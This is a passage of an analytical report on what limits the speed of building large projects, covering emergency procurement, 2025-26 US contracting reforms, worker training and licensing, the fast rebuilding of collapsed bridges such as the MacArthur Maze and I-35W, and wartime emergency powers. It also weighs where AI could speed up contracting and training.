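Some emergency purchases went badly. In April 2020, the health department agreed to buy 43,000 ventilators from Philips for about $15,000 each, although it already had a contract with the company for a similar model at about $3,280. Congressional staff estimated that the department might have overpaid by up to $500 million. It canceled the rest of the order that August. The government had reserved space in a Baltimore factory run by Emergent BioSolutions, where workers contaminated one company's vaccine with ingredients from another's. Congressional investigators concluded that quality problems there led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

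Less competition also makes favoritism easier. In 2020, Britain set up a fast lane for protective equipment suppliers recommended by ministers, members of parliament and senior officials. The National Audit Office found that about one in ten of these suppliers won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the others. Some of the recommended companies may have been better suppliers, but officials often did not record why they chose them.

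Outsiders can find such problems only if records exist. By March 2021, US agencies had committed at least $12.5 billion to the COVID-19 response through other transaction agreements, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021). The Defense Department routed $7.2 billion of that through one firm that manages groups of contractors, and GAO called for more transparency and oversight.

Slow buying doesn't prevent waste either. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) finds that since 1990 the most expensive weapons programs have wasted billions while often failing to deliver anything usable. Auditors can calculate overpayments from invoices, but invoices don't show the harm done when a vehicle arrives two years late, so audits tend to make fast buying look worse than it is. When delay leads to deaths, it can be reasonable to overpay for some equipment to get it sooner, provided someone checks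 the contracts afterward.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has tried to make ordinary contracting faster too. On 2 May 2025, officials began rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases. They issued the new text as temporary guidance that agencies could use before the formal rule was ready, according to Inside Government Contracts. The Pentagon published its own reform strategy that November. The annual defense law followed on 18 December. Berger, Vera and Johnson (2026) note in *National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2026 Emphasizes Reforms, Speed, and Efficiencies* that it passed the House with broad support from both parties.

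The new rules show little sign of an effect so far. In July 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* found that the department had struggled to carry out even its existing speed reforms. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* reports that the average time to deliver a major weapon had risen to over 12 years, and that GAO expected it to rise further. Most of those programs began long before 2025, so the average is a poor measure of the new rules' effect. GAO's data on award lead times would be a better measure, but they end in 2022.

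An older fast track suggests that signing a contract sooner doesn't help much if engineers still need the same years to make the technology work. Since 2016, the department has been able to use it to skip much of the usual review and aim for a working prototype within five years. Nearly half of the 40 programs that took this path between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, according to ExecutiveGov. One of them is a hypersonic cruise missile, for which the Air Force has cut planned test flights from seven to five. Officials still told GAO that the schedule had "effectively zero margin left," as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports.

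### What software could shorten

Much of the work of awarding a contract is reading, writing and calculation, which AI could do quickly. It could draft the solicitation, check each proposal against the requirements and compare a company's prices with thousands of earlier contracts. By law, companies generally get at least 30 days to respond to a solicitation for a large purchase. If everything else took no time, the median lead time for the largest contracts would fall from 322 days to 30, though a protest could add another 100. Award lead time could therefore shrink far more than many permitting delays.

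The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces, already orders simple goods quickly. Nearly 90 percent of its orders above $250,000 are signed on the day they are solicited, often with the help of automation. This is possible because people have already negotiated the terms in a long-term contract. An agency that expected to need many transformers or prefabricated buildings could negotiate such contracts now and let software place the orders later, within limits set by a contracting officer.

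Awarding a new $300 million contract is harder to automate. An official has to answer for the choice and may want weeks to understand a recommendation that software produced in minutes. Companies can use the same software to write more proposals and more protests. In September 2025, GAO dismissed protests from Oready, a company whose filings repeatedly cited decisions that didn't exist. Better models would make fewer such errors, and protests written with them would take longer to answer.

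Price negotiations might speed up if software on both sides could explore thousands of possible terms overnight. In a purchase without competition, though, the company usually has to disclose its costs and certify that they are accurate. It may also prefer to take its time if the agency has no other supplier.

Instant evaluation could shorten the Army's radar purchase by up to 292 days if the money were already available, but it would save no time if the competition would have finished before the appropriation anyway. Congress could provide the money much sooner. In March 2020, it passed a relief law of about $2 trillion eight days after a senator introduced the first version, though a radar network would probably not get the same priority.

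## Recruiting and training workers

Once a builder has a contract, it has to find workers. A large chip plant under construction can have around 10,000 on site each day, according to SEMI, the chip industry's trade association. Getting them to the site and working well takes several steps, each limited by different things.

| Step | What takes the time | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding workers | Advertising, interviews, bargaining over pay, visas for foreigners | Agreement, and law for visas |
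| Moving and housing them | Building beds, water supply and roads | Physical, plus local permits |
| Training them | Hours of practice | Physical |
| Licensing them | Required experience and exams | Legal |
| Making a new team productive | Learning the site and how the others work | Physical, and partly agreement |

Training counts as a physical limit here because people need repetition to learn a skill, and no official can waive that. But a licensing rule can make training take longer than learning the skill requires. If a state requires 8,000 hours of experience for a license, someone who masters the job in 3,000 still has to work the other 5,000.

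### Electricians and reactor operators

Most US electricians learn their trade in an apprenticeship of four or five years. Apprentices typically get 2,000 hours of paid training on the job each year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*, so they finish with 8,000 to 10,000. They do useful work from early on, but a builder has to wait four or five years before they can work unsupervised and teach others.

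Reactor operators need a personal license from the NRC. A guideline summary published by the NRC calls for about 18 months of experience at a nuclear plant or military reactor, or 27 months at another kind of power plant. Site training then usually takes 18 to 24 months, and the exam takes about two weeks. A newcomer who starts at a nuclear plant therefore needs at least three years. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing*, the license is valid only at the plant where the operator trained, so a company can't quickly staff a new control room by hiring licensed operators from other plants.

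Today this training need not delay a plant's opening, because the owner can train operators while the builders finish the reactor. If machines cut construction from five years to six months, the 18 months of site training would delay the opening. The owner could start the course during the permit review instead, at the risk of paying operators for a plant that never gets approved.

### Shortages in 2025 and 2026

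In the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 42 percent of construction firms reported that a shortage of workers had delayed their projects, down from 45 percent in 2025. Worker shortages were the most common cause of delay, ahead of electrical equipment (29 percent) and government delays such as missing approvals or inspectors (26 percent). These figures are shares of firms, so a firm that waited two years for a permit counts the same as one that waited two weeks for plumbers. The association lobbies for training money and work visas, which gives it a reason to emphasize shortages.

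Electricians were the hardest craft workers to find, with 81 percent of the firms hiring them reporting difficulty. But 37 percent of all firms had cut their staff by at least 5 percent over the year, so the shortage is concentrated in certain skills and places.

Data centers are one reason construction workers are scarce. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) relays a CNBC report that electricians in Abilene, Texas, are moving to sites that pay at least three times as much. It also notes that the often-quoted figure of 349,000 more workers needed in 2026 is for all US construction, not just data centers. Higher pay can fill one site quickly, but at first it mostly takes workers from other sites. Fortune (2026) reports that data centers have worsened labor shortages for apartments, factories and healthcare buildings, while the Trump administration's immigration crackdown has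 largely cut off a traditional source of workers.

Chip companies also need people to run their plants. A 2026 study by McKinsey and two industry groups projects a shortfall of 127,000 to 157,000 engineers, technicians and computer scientists by 2030, according to In Business Phoenix's *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) reports from a government survey that engineers new to the industry typically need another one to two years of training after they are hired.

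### What delayed TSMC's first Arizona plant

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started building in Phoenix in April 2021 and planned to begin production in 2024. In July 2023, its chairman, Mark Liu, moved the date to 2025. He blamed a shortage of workers who knew how to install equipment in a chip plant, and the company sent hundreds of experienced people from Taiwan (Shilov, 2023, *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*).

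Aaron Butler, who led the council of Arizona's building unions, rejected that explanation. He said that local workers had built Intel's plants for 40 years and that the unions had supplied all the labor hours TSMC requested. He accused the company of wanting an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign workers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AZ Union Fires Back at TSMC's 'Offensive' Claims of Unskilled U.S. Workers*. Verdict attributed the delay to a clash between managers used to working without unions and American workers who considered the site unsafe.

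Liu and Butler could both have been right about the facts. The unions may have supplied every hour of labor TSMC asked for, even if few of those workers had ever installed TSMC's particular machines. Labor was not the only problem, either. Nikkei Asia had reported in early 2022 that labor shortages, COVID-19 and slow construction licensing had already put the plant three to six months behind schedule. Separating the causes would require the site's records of when machines could not be installed for lack of workers.

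In December 2023, TSMC and the unions signed an agreement on training, safety and the use of foreign specialists. The plant began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, sooner than Liu had warned. By July 2026, it was contributing to TSMC's profits, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

### How fast a workforce could train itself

In principle, a skilled workforce can grow very quickly if recruits go on to teach. Suppose 10,000 skilled workers each train two recruits in six months, and everyone then does the same again. The number of skilled workers after *n* rounds is

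N = 10,000 × (1 + 2)ⁿ

That gives 30,000 after six months and 90,000 after a year. The real rate would be much lower. The table applies a few invented but reasonable corrections, with each row adding to the ones above it.

| Assumption | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone trains two recruits and nobody leaves | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| Only half the skilled workers can teach | 20,000 | 40,000 |
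| 30 percent of recruits drop out | 17,000 | 28,900 |
| Graduates work for six months before they teach | 17,000 | 24,000 |

Not every skilled worker can train recruits well, because some have to keep building and others teach badly. Recruits also often drop out. In the 2026 contractors' survey, 42 percent of firms reported that new hires never showed up or quit soon after starting.

The delay before new workers teach protects quality. In the original example, 60,000 of the 90,000 workers have just finished training, and 40,000 of those learned from someone who was a beginner six months earlier. A mistake one instructor makes in the first round can spread to eight other workers within a year.

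Housing could be a tighter limit than teaching. If a remote site can add 1,000 beds a month, only 6,000 recruits can move there in the first half of the year, in time to finish training by year's end. The skilled workforce would then reach at most 16,000.

### How the United States did it from 1940 to 1945

US shipyards employed about 168,000 people in June 1940 and more than 1.5 million in 1943. That ninefold increase took about three years, compared with one year in the example, though shipyard owners also had to wait for orders and build new yards. They could recruit from about 8 million people who were unemployed in 1940 and millions of women who were ready to take jobs.

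Employers split skilled jobs into simple tasks and taught most of these recruits only one or two, rather than a whole traditional craft. Shipyards built large sections of hull on the ground and turned them over so that new welders could work facing down, the easiest position.

The government's Training Within Industry program spread this method. In 1940, the armed forces needed more lens grinders, who traditionally took five years to train. The program's staff found that most of a grinder's tasks required little skill, so they gave those to beginners and left the hard ones to experienced grinders. By the program's account, this cut training to about two months.

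The program then concentrated on teaching supervisors how to train recruits. Its Job Instruction course took ten hours over five sessions. Supervisors learned to break a job into steps, demonstrate it, have the recruit do and explain each step, and check back later. A small staff trained instructors, who trained supervisors in their own plants. By 1945, about 1.75 million people in more than 16,000 plants had completed at least one of the program's courses.

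Plants reported large savings in training time, but they had little reason to report failures. *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2022) provides better evidence. It compares firms that received the training with firms that applied but never got it, and finds lasting improvements in the trained firms' performance.

Building faster somewhat reduced quality. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), the economist Peter Thompson found that the yards had achieved part of their famous productivity gains by building worse ships.

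Hanford, the plutonium plant that the chemical company DuPont built in the Washington desert, shows how hard it was to keep workers. DuPont interviewed about 262,000 people and hired about 94,000, roughly two for every job in a construction force that peaked at around 45,000 in 1944. It also had to build a camp for about 50,000 residents, with mess halls and a huge trailer park. Many workers quit after dust storms, which the others called "termination winds," and better training would have done little to keep them.

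### Whether AI could replace the training

The wartime method required one person to divide up each job and another to teach it. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI systems to take over much of this work in the first of the three stages of the industrial explosion they describe. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that the AI could watch them and advise each one in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because individual workers would produce about twice as much, better-run firms three times as much, and the number of manual workers would double as people left office jobs.

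The last factor depends to some extent on untrained people being able to do skilled work, which Davidson and Hadshar don't say outright. If the former office workers were only half as productive as the others, that factor would fall from 2 to 1.5 and the product of all three from 12 to 9. The estimate is more sensitive to the threefold gain from better-run firms. Some of today's best firms are productive because they hire the best workers, so multiplying the two factors may count the same advantage twice. If better management multiplied productivity by only 1.5, the product would be 6.

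Trials of AI guidance in physical tasks have been encouraging. Akhil Narang and colleagues (2021) asked eight nurses with no experience of heart ultrasound to scan 240 patients, using software that showed them how to move the probe. Nearly 99 percent of the scans were good enough for cardiologists to judge the size of the heart's main pumping chamber. But the nurses already knew how to handle patients, and they had to capture only a limited set of views.

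Studies of assembly work show smaller gains in speed. Researchers at Iowa State University had people assemble a mock aircraft wing. Those who saw the instructions through a headset finished 16 percent faster than those who saw similar instructions on a tablet, and they made fewer errors than people who followed ordinary instructions on a screen (Hoover and colleagues, 2020).

Guidance can also teach the wrong habits. Ali Fazlollahi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 70 medical students to different kinds of instruction in a simulated brain operation. Students with an AI tutor scored higher than those with a remote human expert, but a later analysis found that the AI-tutored students had also become slower in some movements.

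In both the ultrasound trial and the lens grinders' case, beginners quickly learned a narrow part of an expert's job. AI systems in 2026 are far better at interpreting images and explaining what to do than the software in these trials, so they could probably guide beginners through many more tasks. Wiring identical server halls would be a good candidate. Tracing a fault in an old building is harder, and so is difficult welding, because a welder who knows exactly what to do still needs practice to keep a steady hand. None of these trials tested whether beginners could do a whole trade safely for months.

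### Licenses, willingness and robots

Even if AI guidance made a beginner as skilled as an electrician, most states would still require a license to work independently. Many also limit how many apprentices one electrician may supervise. If that limit is one and an apprenticeship takes four years, the number of licensed electricians can at best double every four years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects much slower growth, from 821,000 electricians in 2025 to 896,900 in 2035.

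Governments can relax licensing rules without training anyone. In 2020, many states let nurses licensed in other states start work immediately. Federal regulations now allow some advanced reactors to use "generally licensed" operators, who train under the owner's program and don't need an individual NRC license. But licensing rules also protect people. Bad wiring can start a fire years later, and a homeowner can't easily check it, so a state would want good evidence that guided beginners make few dangerous mistakes.

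Workers also have to agree to do the work. Many office workers wouldn't want to spend their days on a construction site with a camera recording every movement, and unions would probably bargain over how employers used the recordings. Contractors in the 2026 survey most often said that recruits left early because the work wasn't what they had expected, and next most often because it was physically demanding. Higher pay would persuade some people to stay, and an AI system could match people to jobs they were likely to tolerate.

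Robots would remove most of these limits. Once one robot could wire a building, its owner could copy the software to the others in minutes. Builders wouldn't have to house robots, or replace workers who quit after a dust storm. Someone would still have to take legal responsibility for the work, and states that license electricians would have to decide whether a robot could work without one on site.

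Building the robots also takes time. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, according to Davidson and Hadshar. They expect a doubling time of one year when robots first start building robots. At that rate, 10,000 robots would become 90,000 in a little over three years, about as long as the wartime shipyards took to expand their workforce ninefold. Later doublings could be much faster.

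## Emergency rebuilding of bridges and highways

When a busy bridge collapses, almost everyone wants it rebuilt. Officials may approve plans in days, hire a builder within weeks and pay for night work. People who want faster permitting often cite such cases as evidence that ordinary projects could be built as fast.

| Collapse | Days to reopening | What officials waived or shortened | Contract | Bonus per day early | Cost |
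|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Monica Freeway, Los Angeles, 17 January 1994 | 85 (permanent) | Open bidding, regional planning and air quality checks | Invited companies bid on price and time | $200,000 | $14.9 million bid, $14.8 million bonus |
| MacArthur Maze, Oakland, 29 April 2007 | 8 for the lower road (temporary braces), 25 for the upper (permanent) | Public advertising for bids | Lowest of seven bids | $200,000, up to $5 million | $867,075 bid, $5 million bonus (upper road) |
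| I-35W bridge, Minneapolis, 1 August 2007 | 414 (permanent) | Most public involvement | One team designs and builds, chosen on price, time and quality | $200,000 | $234 million bid, $25 million in bonuses |
| Morandi Bridge, Genoa, 14 August 2018 | About 720 (permanent) | Most Italian law except criminal, anti-mafia and EU rules | Direct negotiation | – | €202 million contract |
| I-95, Philadelphia, 11 June 2023 | 12 (temporary) | State bidding rules | Emergency contracts without competition | – | $25–30 million estimate |

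The Los Angeles dates and bonus come from *Effects of Catastrophic Events on Transportation System Management and Operations* (DeBlasio, Zamora and colleagues, 2002), and the bid comes from the Los Angeles Times article *The 1994 earthquake smashed the 10 Freeway* (2023).

The road that Philadelphia opened in 12 days was temporary. Crews filled the gap with a light material made from recycled glass and paved six lanes on top, and work on the permanent bridge continued into 2024. Washington State also used a temporary replacement after part of the I-5 bridge over the Skagit River fell on 23 May 2013. According to Equipment World (2015), temporary spans carried traffic after 27 days, and the permanent span opened to full-speed traffic after 115 days.

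The Genoa bridge replacement took the longest, even though it had the broadest waivers. A special commissioner could override almost any rule, but prosecutors needed evidence from the wreckage, and crews had to demolish what remained of the old bridge and build a viaduct more than a kilometer long.

### Day by day at the MacArthur Maze

The MacArthur Maze is a highway interchange at the Oakland end of the Bay Bridge. At 3:41 a.m. on Sunday, 29 April 2007, a tanker truck carrying 8,600 gallons of fuel overturned there and burned. The heat softened the steel under an upper road, and 160 feet of that road fell onto the one below.

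The same day, the governor signed an emergency proclamation that released money and allowed informal bidding, according to Caltrans, California's transportation department. A demolition company was on site within 12 hours. Caltrans also began a worldwide search for steel, according to *Quick Response* (Franklin, Wahbeh and colleagues, 2007), an account by engineers from Caltrans and a consulting firm.

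By Tuesday the engineers knew what steel they could get. Ready-made beams of the right size would have taken weeks to get, so they designed girders that a workshop could weld from available plate. They used thicker plates than necessary to reduce the welding, and rejected concrete because its weight would have required stronger foundations. The plans and contract documents were ready on Thursday.

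Caltrans skipped advertising and approached contractors it knew could do the work, according to Construction Equipment Guide. On Monday, 7 May, it opened seven bids at 10 a.m. and chose C.C. Myers at 3:30 p.m., as Roads & Bridges' *Caltrans awards I-580 contract* (2007) reported. The lower road reopened at about the same time. By Tuesday a senior Caltrans reviewer was working full-time at the steel workshop. On Thursday the two sides agreed on the welding plan, and the workshop started work that evening. The upper road reopened two weeks later, on 24 May.

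The contract gave Caltrans 24 hours to answer anything the builder submitted. Franklin and colleagues note that such answers normally take several days to several weeks. If a job needs ten answers in sequence, the builder waits 20 weeks when each takes two weeks, but only ten days when each takes a day. Caltrans met the deadline by adding reviewers and reading drafts before the official copies arrived, so most of the time saved was probably time that submissions would have spent waiting for review. Caltrans also put one engineer in charge of deciding whether slightly nonstandard material was good enough to use.

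The winning bid was about a sixth of the state's $5.2 million estimate, so Myers almost certainly counted on the bonus. The company finished about a month before the 27 June deadline and earned the maximum bonus of $5 million, according to ENR's *$5-Mil Bonus for Contractor in Bay Area Bridge Repair*.

### How Minneapolis signed a contract in 68 days

The I-35W bridge was a much larger job than the Maze, and the state had no design for a replacement. Vested's *How the Minnesota Department of Transportation Turned the I-35 Bridge Tragedy* (2022), a business case study that promotes a method of contracting, puts the normal time before construction at up to five years. The state asked companies for their qualifications four days after the collapse, got federal environmental approval on day 22, received bids on day 44 and awarded the contract on day 68.

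Officials completed the environmental review quickly but didn't waive it. The Federal Highway Administration's *Meeting Environmental Requirements After a Bridge Collapse* (2008) concludes that the project met the same standards as any other of its size. The project qualified for a categorical exclusion, partly because the new bridge would follow roughly the old route. An agreement on protecting historic sites, including an old rail yard, took four days instead of the usual month. However, officials skipped most of the usual public involvement.

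While companies prepared their bids, the state also obtained eight of the ten permits, negotiated the relocation of a gas main and arranged to remove five railroad tracks. It chose a *design-build* contract, in which one team designs and builds the project and can start building before it has finished the drawings. A 2001 state law already allowed such contracts, so the state needed no emergency waiver. Earlier design-build competitions in Minnesota had taken 6 to 12 months.

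The state scored each bid with a formula, in which the lowest result won:

(price + days × $200,000) / technical score

The winner, a joint venture of Flatiron and Manson, had the highest price and tied for the longest schedule, 437 days. A rival offered to finish in 367 days for $57 million less. But Flatiron-Manson had a technical score of 91 against the rival's 66, so the state accepted a higher price and a later opening for the bid it considered better. ENR's *MNDOT Awards I-35W Contract And Unveils Conceptual Design* reports that losing bidders protested. Opponents also challenged the award in court, but the state supreme court upheld it in 2010, two years after the bridge opened.

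### What the bonuses bought

The Los Angeles earthquake damaged several freeways at once, which allows a rough comparison of bonuses under the same emergency rules. DeBlasio and colleagues give dates for five contracts, which can be used to calculate the time saved.

| Contract | Bonus per day | Days early | Share of allowed time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Monica Freeway (I-10) | $200,000 | 74 | 53% |
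| I-5 at Gavin Canyon | $150,000 | 33 | 23% |
| I-5 and State Route 14 interchange, first stage | $100,000 | 35 | 24% |
| State Route 118, eastbound | $50,000 | 8 | 8% |
| I-5 and State Route 14 interchange, later stage | $20,000 | 0 | 0% |

Projects with larger bonuses tended to save more time, but the bidding process may explain part of this pattern. When companies compete on price plus a charge for each day, a bidder can cut its price by $2 million and add ten days at $200,000 each without changing its score. If it then finishes ten days early, it gets the $2 million back as a bonus. The reported time savings can therefore include days that the builder never expected to need. The busiest roads also had the largest bonuses and probably received the most attention from officials, which may have sped up the work too.

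Builders did work unusually hard for the money. Myers, which also rebuilt the Santa Monica Freeway, hired five times the usual number of carpenters and ironworkers and worked them around the clock, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Valley Freeway Quake Repairs on Schedule*. The closure cost the local economy about $1 million a day, so the bonus paid for itself if it brought the opening forward by at least 15 of the 74 days.

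Bonuses can also speed up planned work. In 2020, Caltrans offered $1 million a day for early completion of a $37 million overpass job in San Francisco. The builder finished in 9 days instead of 18, according to KTVU's *California contractor earns $8M bonus for early finish on San Francisco overpass*. According to the contractor, Myers & Sons, Caltrans had scheduled the job for July but moved it to April because the pandemic had reduced traffic. The nine days do not include any of the earlier planning.

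Workers and materials are harder to provide for every project at once. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that after the Los Angeles earthquake, contractors worried about getting enough steel reinforcing bars on time.

### Why Baltimore's bridge is taking years

The cargo ship *Dali* hit Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge on 26 March 2024, and the bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. Congress later agreed to cover the full cost of replacing it. WYPR's *Feds grant critical environmental approval for Key Bridge reconstruction* (2024) reported that federal officials approved a categorical exclusion on 23 July, 119 days after the collapse. The Banner explains that the new bridge qualified because it would have the same location and number of lanes as the old one.

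Within two weeks of the Key Bridge collapse, Maryland estimated that rebuilding would cost less than $2 billion, and it soon set a target of opening in fall 2028. In November 2025, the Maryland Transportation Authority (2025) raised the estimate to $4.3–5.2 billion and moved the opening to late 2030. States Newsroom's *Transportation officials hold firm on $5.2 billion price tag* (2026) mentions reports of estimates nearly twice as high. Officials were still aiming for 2030 in November 2026, according to Focal News' *Maryland taps Joseph B. Fay Co. for $38.6M Key Bridge debris removal* (2026). But the state hadn't yet hired a builder for the main span, so the date is uncertain.

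This project is far larger than the quick rebuilds. The new bridge will be more than two miles long, with a main span of 1,665 feet, compared with 504 feet in Minneapolis. Maryland can't copy the old bridge, because modern ships need more room and the piers need protection from another collision. The protective fenders will be larger than a football field. Each of the two towers will stand on steel piles more than 200 feet long and eight feet wide. As of 1 October 2026, crews had completed 55 percent of the piles for one tower and 26 percent for the other, according to the Maryland Transportation Authority's *Progress Dashboard*.

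The state and its builder also failed to agree on a price. In 2024, Maryland hired Kiewit for design and early construction and gave it the exclusive right to bid on the rest. Equipment World's *Maryland DTA Defends $5.2B Estimate to Rebuild Baltimore's Key Bridge* reports that the state found Kiewit's price "unacceptable." Maryland decided in April 2026 to look for other builders, and it later split the work into four contracts. The federal transportation secretary had pressed for new bids, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers on Promise* (2026).

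The state announced the original two-year delay five months before its break with Kiewit, and attributed the delay to material costs and the pier protection, so the price dispute doesn't explain it. The dispute may not have delayed the opening much so far, since Kiewit has kept driving piles and that work should last until spring 2027. If the state still has no builder for the main span by then, the lack of a contract could start to delay the opening.

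Simplified procedures helped. The Maryland Transportation Authority reports that designers finished 70 percent of the design in 14 months, while other projects averaged seven years. But the environmental review took only 4 of the roughly 80 months from collapse to planned opening. Eliminating it would have saved at most 5 percent of that time, and probably less, because design work still had to continue.

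### Whether ordinary projects could go as fast

Most of the quick repairs had advantages that a new power line or factory lacks, including an existing route. DeBlasio and colleagues note that in Los Angeles, the exemptions from planning and air quality rules applied only if the state rebuilt the same structure in the same place. The Maze engineers could also reuse the original layout, though the Minneapolis bridge shows that a new design need not take years.

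Opposition was weak too. The Federal Highway Administration lists seven common causes of delay in highway projects. Four of them largely disappeared after most of the collapses it studied: lack of money or priority, local controversy, organized opposition and weak political support. Several people told the researchers that nobody wanted to be seen obstructing the work. Neighbors also have less reason to object to replacing a bridge they have long lived beside than to building one where there was none.

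The best-known examples are also misleading because people remember the successes. The federal study avoids some of this bias by examining all five bridge collapses it counted in the United States since 2002. Hurricane Katrina destroyed two of the bridges, both in Mississippi, in 2005. There was pressure to move the route of one, and state leaders already disagreed with the transportation department. Both bridges took roughly two years to reopen. Residents also needed food and shelter before bridges, so a bridge may not be the first priority even in an emergency.

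Emergencies can also slow rebuilding, because crews have to clear wreckage and engineers start without plans for a replacement. On an ordinary project, planners can prepare drawings, get permits and order steel before closing a road. In 2004, Caltrans rebuilt 2.8 miles of worn-out freeway at Devore, California, in 210 hours of continuous closures. Doing the work at night would have taken about ten months.

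Bonuses, round-the-clock work, overlapping design and construction, and quick answers to builders should therefore work without an emergency. But an agency would need more staff, or software that could do much of the checking, to give every builder quick answers. A short environmental review will often be possible when a new structure replaces an old one on the same site. The agreement that follows a disaster is much harder to reproduce without one.

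Suppose an ordinary replacement of the Minneapolis bridge would have taken 60 months before construction, the upper end of the normal range, and 24 months to build. The emergency replacement took about 2 months before construction and 11 months to build, so it saved roughly 71 months, about 58 of them before construction.

| Likely source of the saving | Months saved | Share of saving |
|---|---|---|
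| Skipping public involvement | 6–12 | 8–17% |
| Faster competition for the contract | 4–10 | 6–14% |
| Faster construction, through money and effort | 13 | 18% |
| Money, priority and a settled plan from the start | 36–48 | 51–68% |

The 24 months for ordinary construction and the 6 to 12 months for public involvement are guesses, and the last row is what remains after subtracting the other rows. Some of that remainder may come from faster paperwork. If all the time saved before construction counted as procedure, procedure would account for about 80 percent. The smaller share is more plausible, because the environmental review met normal standards and the Federal Highway Administration found that agreement on the project's priority mattered most.

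The same records show how short the wait before construction can be when people agree.

| Case | Days from collapse to contract or start of rebuilding | Days from then to reopening | Total days if rebuilding were ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Maze, upper road | 8 | 17 | 10 |
| Santa Monica Freeway | 19 | 66 | 26 |
| I-35W, Minneapolis | 68 | 346 | 103 |
| Genoa | About 125 | About 595 | About 185 |

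In Minneapolis, the 68 days before the contract would then make up two thirds of the schedule. Those 68 days are still far less than the 24 months of approvals in the invented project from the first section. If that project got its approvals in 68 days, and machines did the design and construction ten times faster, it would take about 6 months instead of 27.6. But its owner would need a site that people had already accepted, available funding and very few opponents.

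## Wartime powers and suspended rules

A damaged bridge can reopen within weeks when almost everyone wants it rebuilt. A government at war can claim that nearly anything it wants to build is just as urgent, and governments have made similar claims in peacetime. Officials need an *emergency power* to act on these claims. Emergency powers are legal authorities to set ordinary rules aside under certain conditions, and they vary widely.

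| Power | Trigger | What it suspends | Who may use it | How long it lasts | What courts can review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US First War Powers Act, 1941 (contracts) | The war | Laws on making and changing contracts | Agencies the president chooses | Until six months after the war | No special limit |
| US border-barrier waiver, 2005 | The secretary's judgment that fast construction requires it | Any legal requirement | The secretary of homeland security | No end date | Only constitutional claims, filed within 60 days |
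| German LNG Acceleration Act, 2022 | Parliament's finding that the country urgently needs gas | Environmental assessment of some import terminals | The authorities that approve terminals | Temporary | Suits go straight to the highest administrative court |
| US Interior Department procedures, 2025 | The president's declaration of an energy emergency | Most of the time for environmental, wildlife and historic reviews | Interior officials, if the applicant asks | One year at a time, if the president renews the emergency | Ordinary review |

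### Waiving, shortening and acting first

Suppose a law requires a 45-day comment period. Officials can waive it and take no comments, or shorten it to perhaps ten days. They can also let construction start at once and conduct the review, including public comment, while the work is under way.

In ordinary construction, acting first is often the mildest option, because the review still takes place and, if it ends halfway through the work, can still change the second half. But suppose the owner of the invented project from the first section starts building as soon as the design is ready, and the 24 months of approvals begin at the same time. Machines ten times faster would finish construction in 2.4 months, almost 22 months before the reviewers reached a decision. The reviewers could still demand changes, and in theory have the plant torn down, but in practice acting first would be close to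 a waiver.

### The Pentagon and Hanford

On Thursday, 17 July 1941, Brigadier General Brehon Somervell, who ran the US Army's construction, told his staff to produce plans by Monday for a headquarters for 40,000 people. The chairman of the federal Commission of Fine Arts objected that the building would spoil the view from Arlington National Cemetery. President Roosevelt settled the dispute within weeks by moving the site farther downriver. Construction of the Pentagon began on 11 September, eight weeks after Somervell's order, and at times the builders got ahead of the architects' drawings. The first employees moved in the following April, and the building was finished in January 1943, after 16 months of construction.

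In January 1943, the Army chose Hanford for the reactors that would make plutonium for atomic bombs. Work on the first one, B Reactor, began that June. Operators started a chain reaction on 26 September 1944, less than 16 months later, although nobody had built a reactor of that size before.

B Reactor's power began to fall within hours because xenon produced by the reaction was absorbing neutrons. The physicists had designed it with 1,500 fuel channels, but engineers at DuPont, which was building the plant, had insisted on 2,004 to be safe. Loading the extra channels solved the problem by the end of December. The extra channels had made the reactor slower to build, but they probably saved the project many months.

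Construction took most of both schedules. With machines ten times faster, the Pentagon would have taken about three and a half months from Somervell's order to completion, and more than half of that time would have passed before construction began.

### What the wartime laws did

Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt signed the First War Powers Act. It let him exempt agencies from the usual contracting laws, so they could pick a company, pay it in advance and change the terms later. The Pentagon's quick start came three months before the act, when a 1940 law already let the Army negotiate contracts without open bidding.

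The Second War Powers Act of March 1942 let the military take possession of land as soon as it filed a court case to acquire it, before the price was settled. About 1,500 people had to leave the area around Hanford, some on 30 days' notice. Many owners fought over the price in court, but their cases couldn't delay construction.

The government also decided who got scarce materials. In September 1942, General Leslie Groves, who led the atomic bomb project, obtained authority to give the highest priority rating to orders that would otherwise delay the project. A federal agency, the Defense Plant Corporation, financed about 2,300 factories and other projects and leased most of them to private companies. A manufacturer that leased a factory didn't have to find a lender or worry about owning an empty building after the war.

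Congress had not yet passed most of the rules that would slow such projects today, so officials didn't need to suspend them. NEPA took effect in 1970, the main permit program for water pollution came in 1972, and the Endangered Species Act in 1973. Nobody needed a license to build a reactor until after the war. The wartime schedules are therefore poor evidence of how much time an emergency power saves, but better evidence of how fast a government can build with few rules, plenty of money and one person who can settle disputes.

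### Germany's first gas terminal

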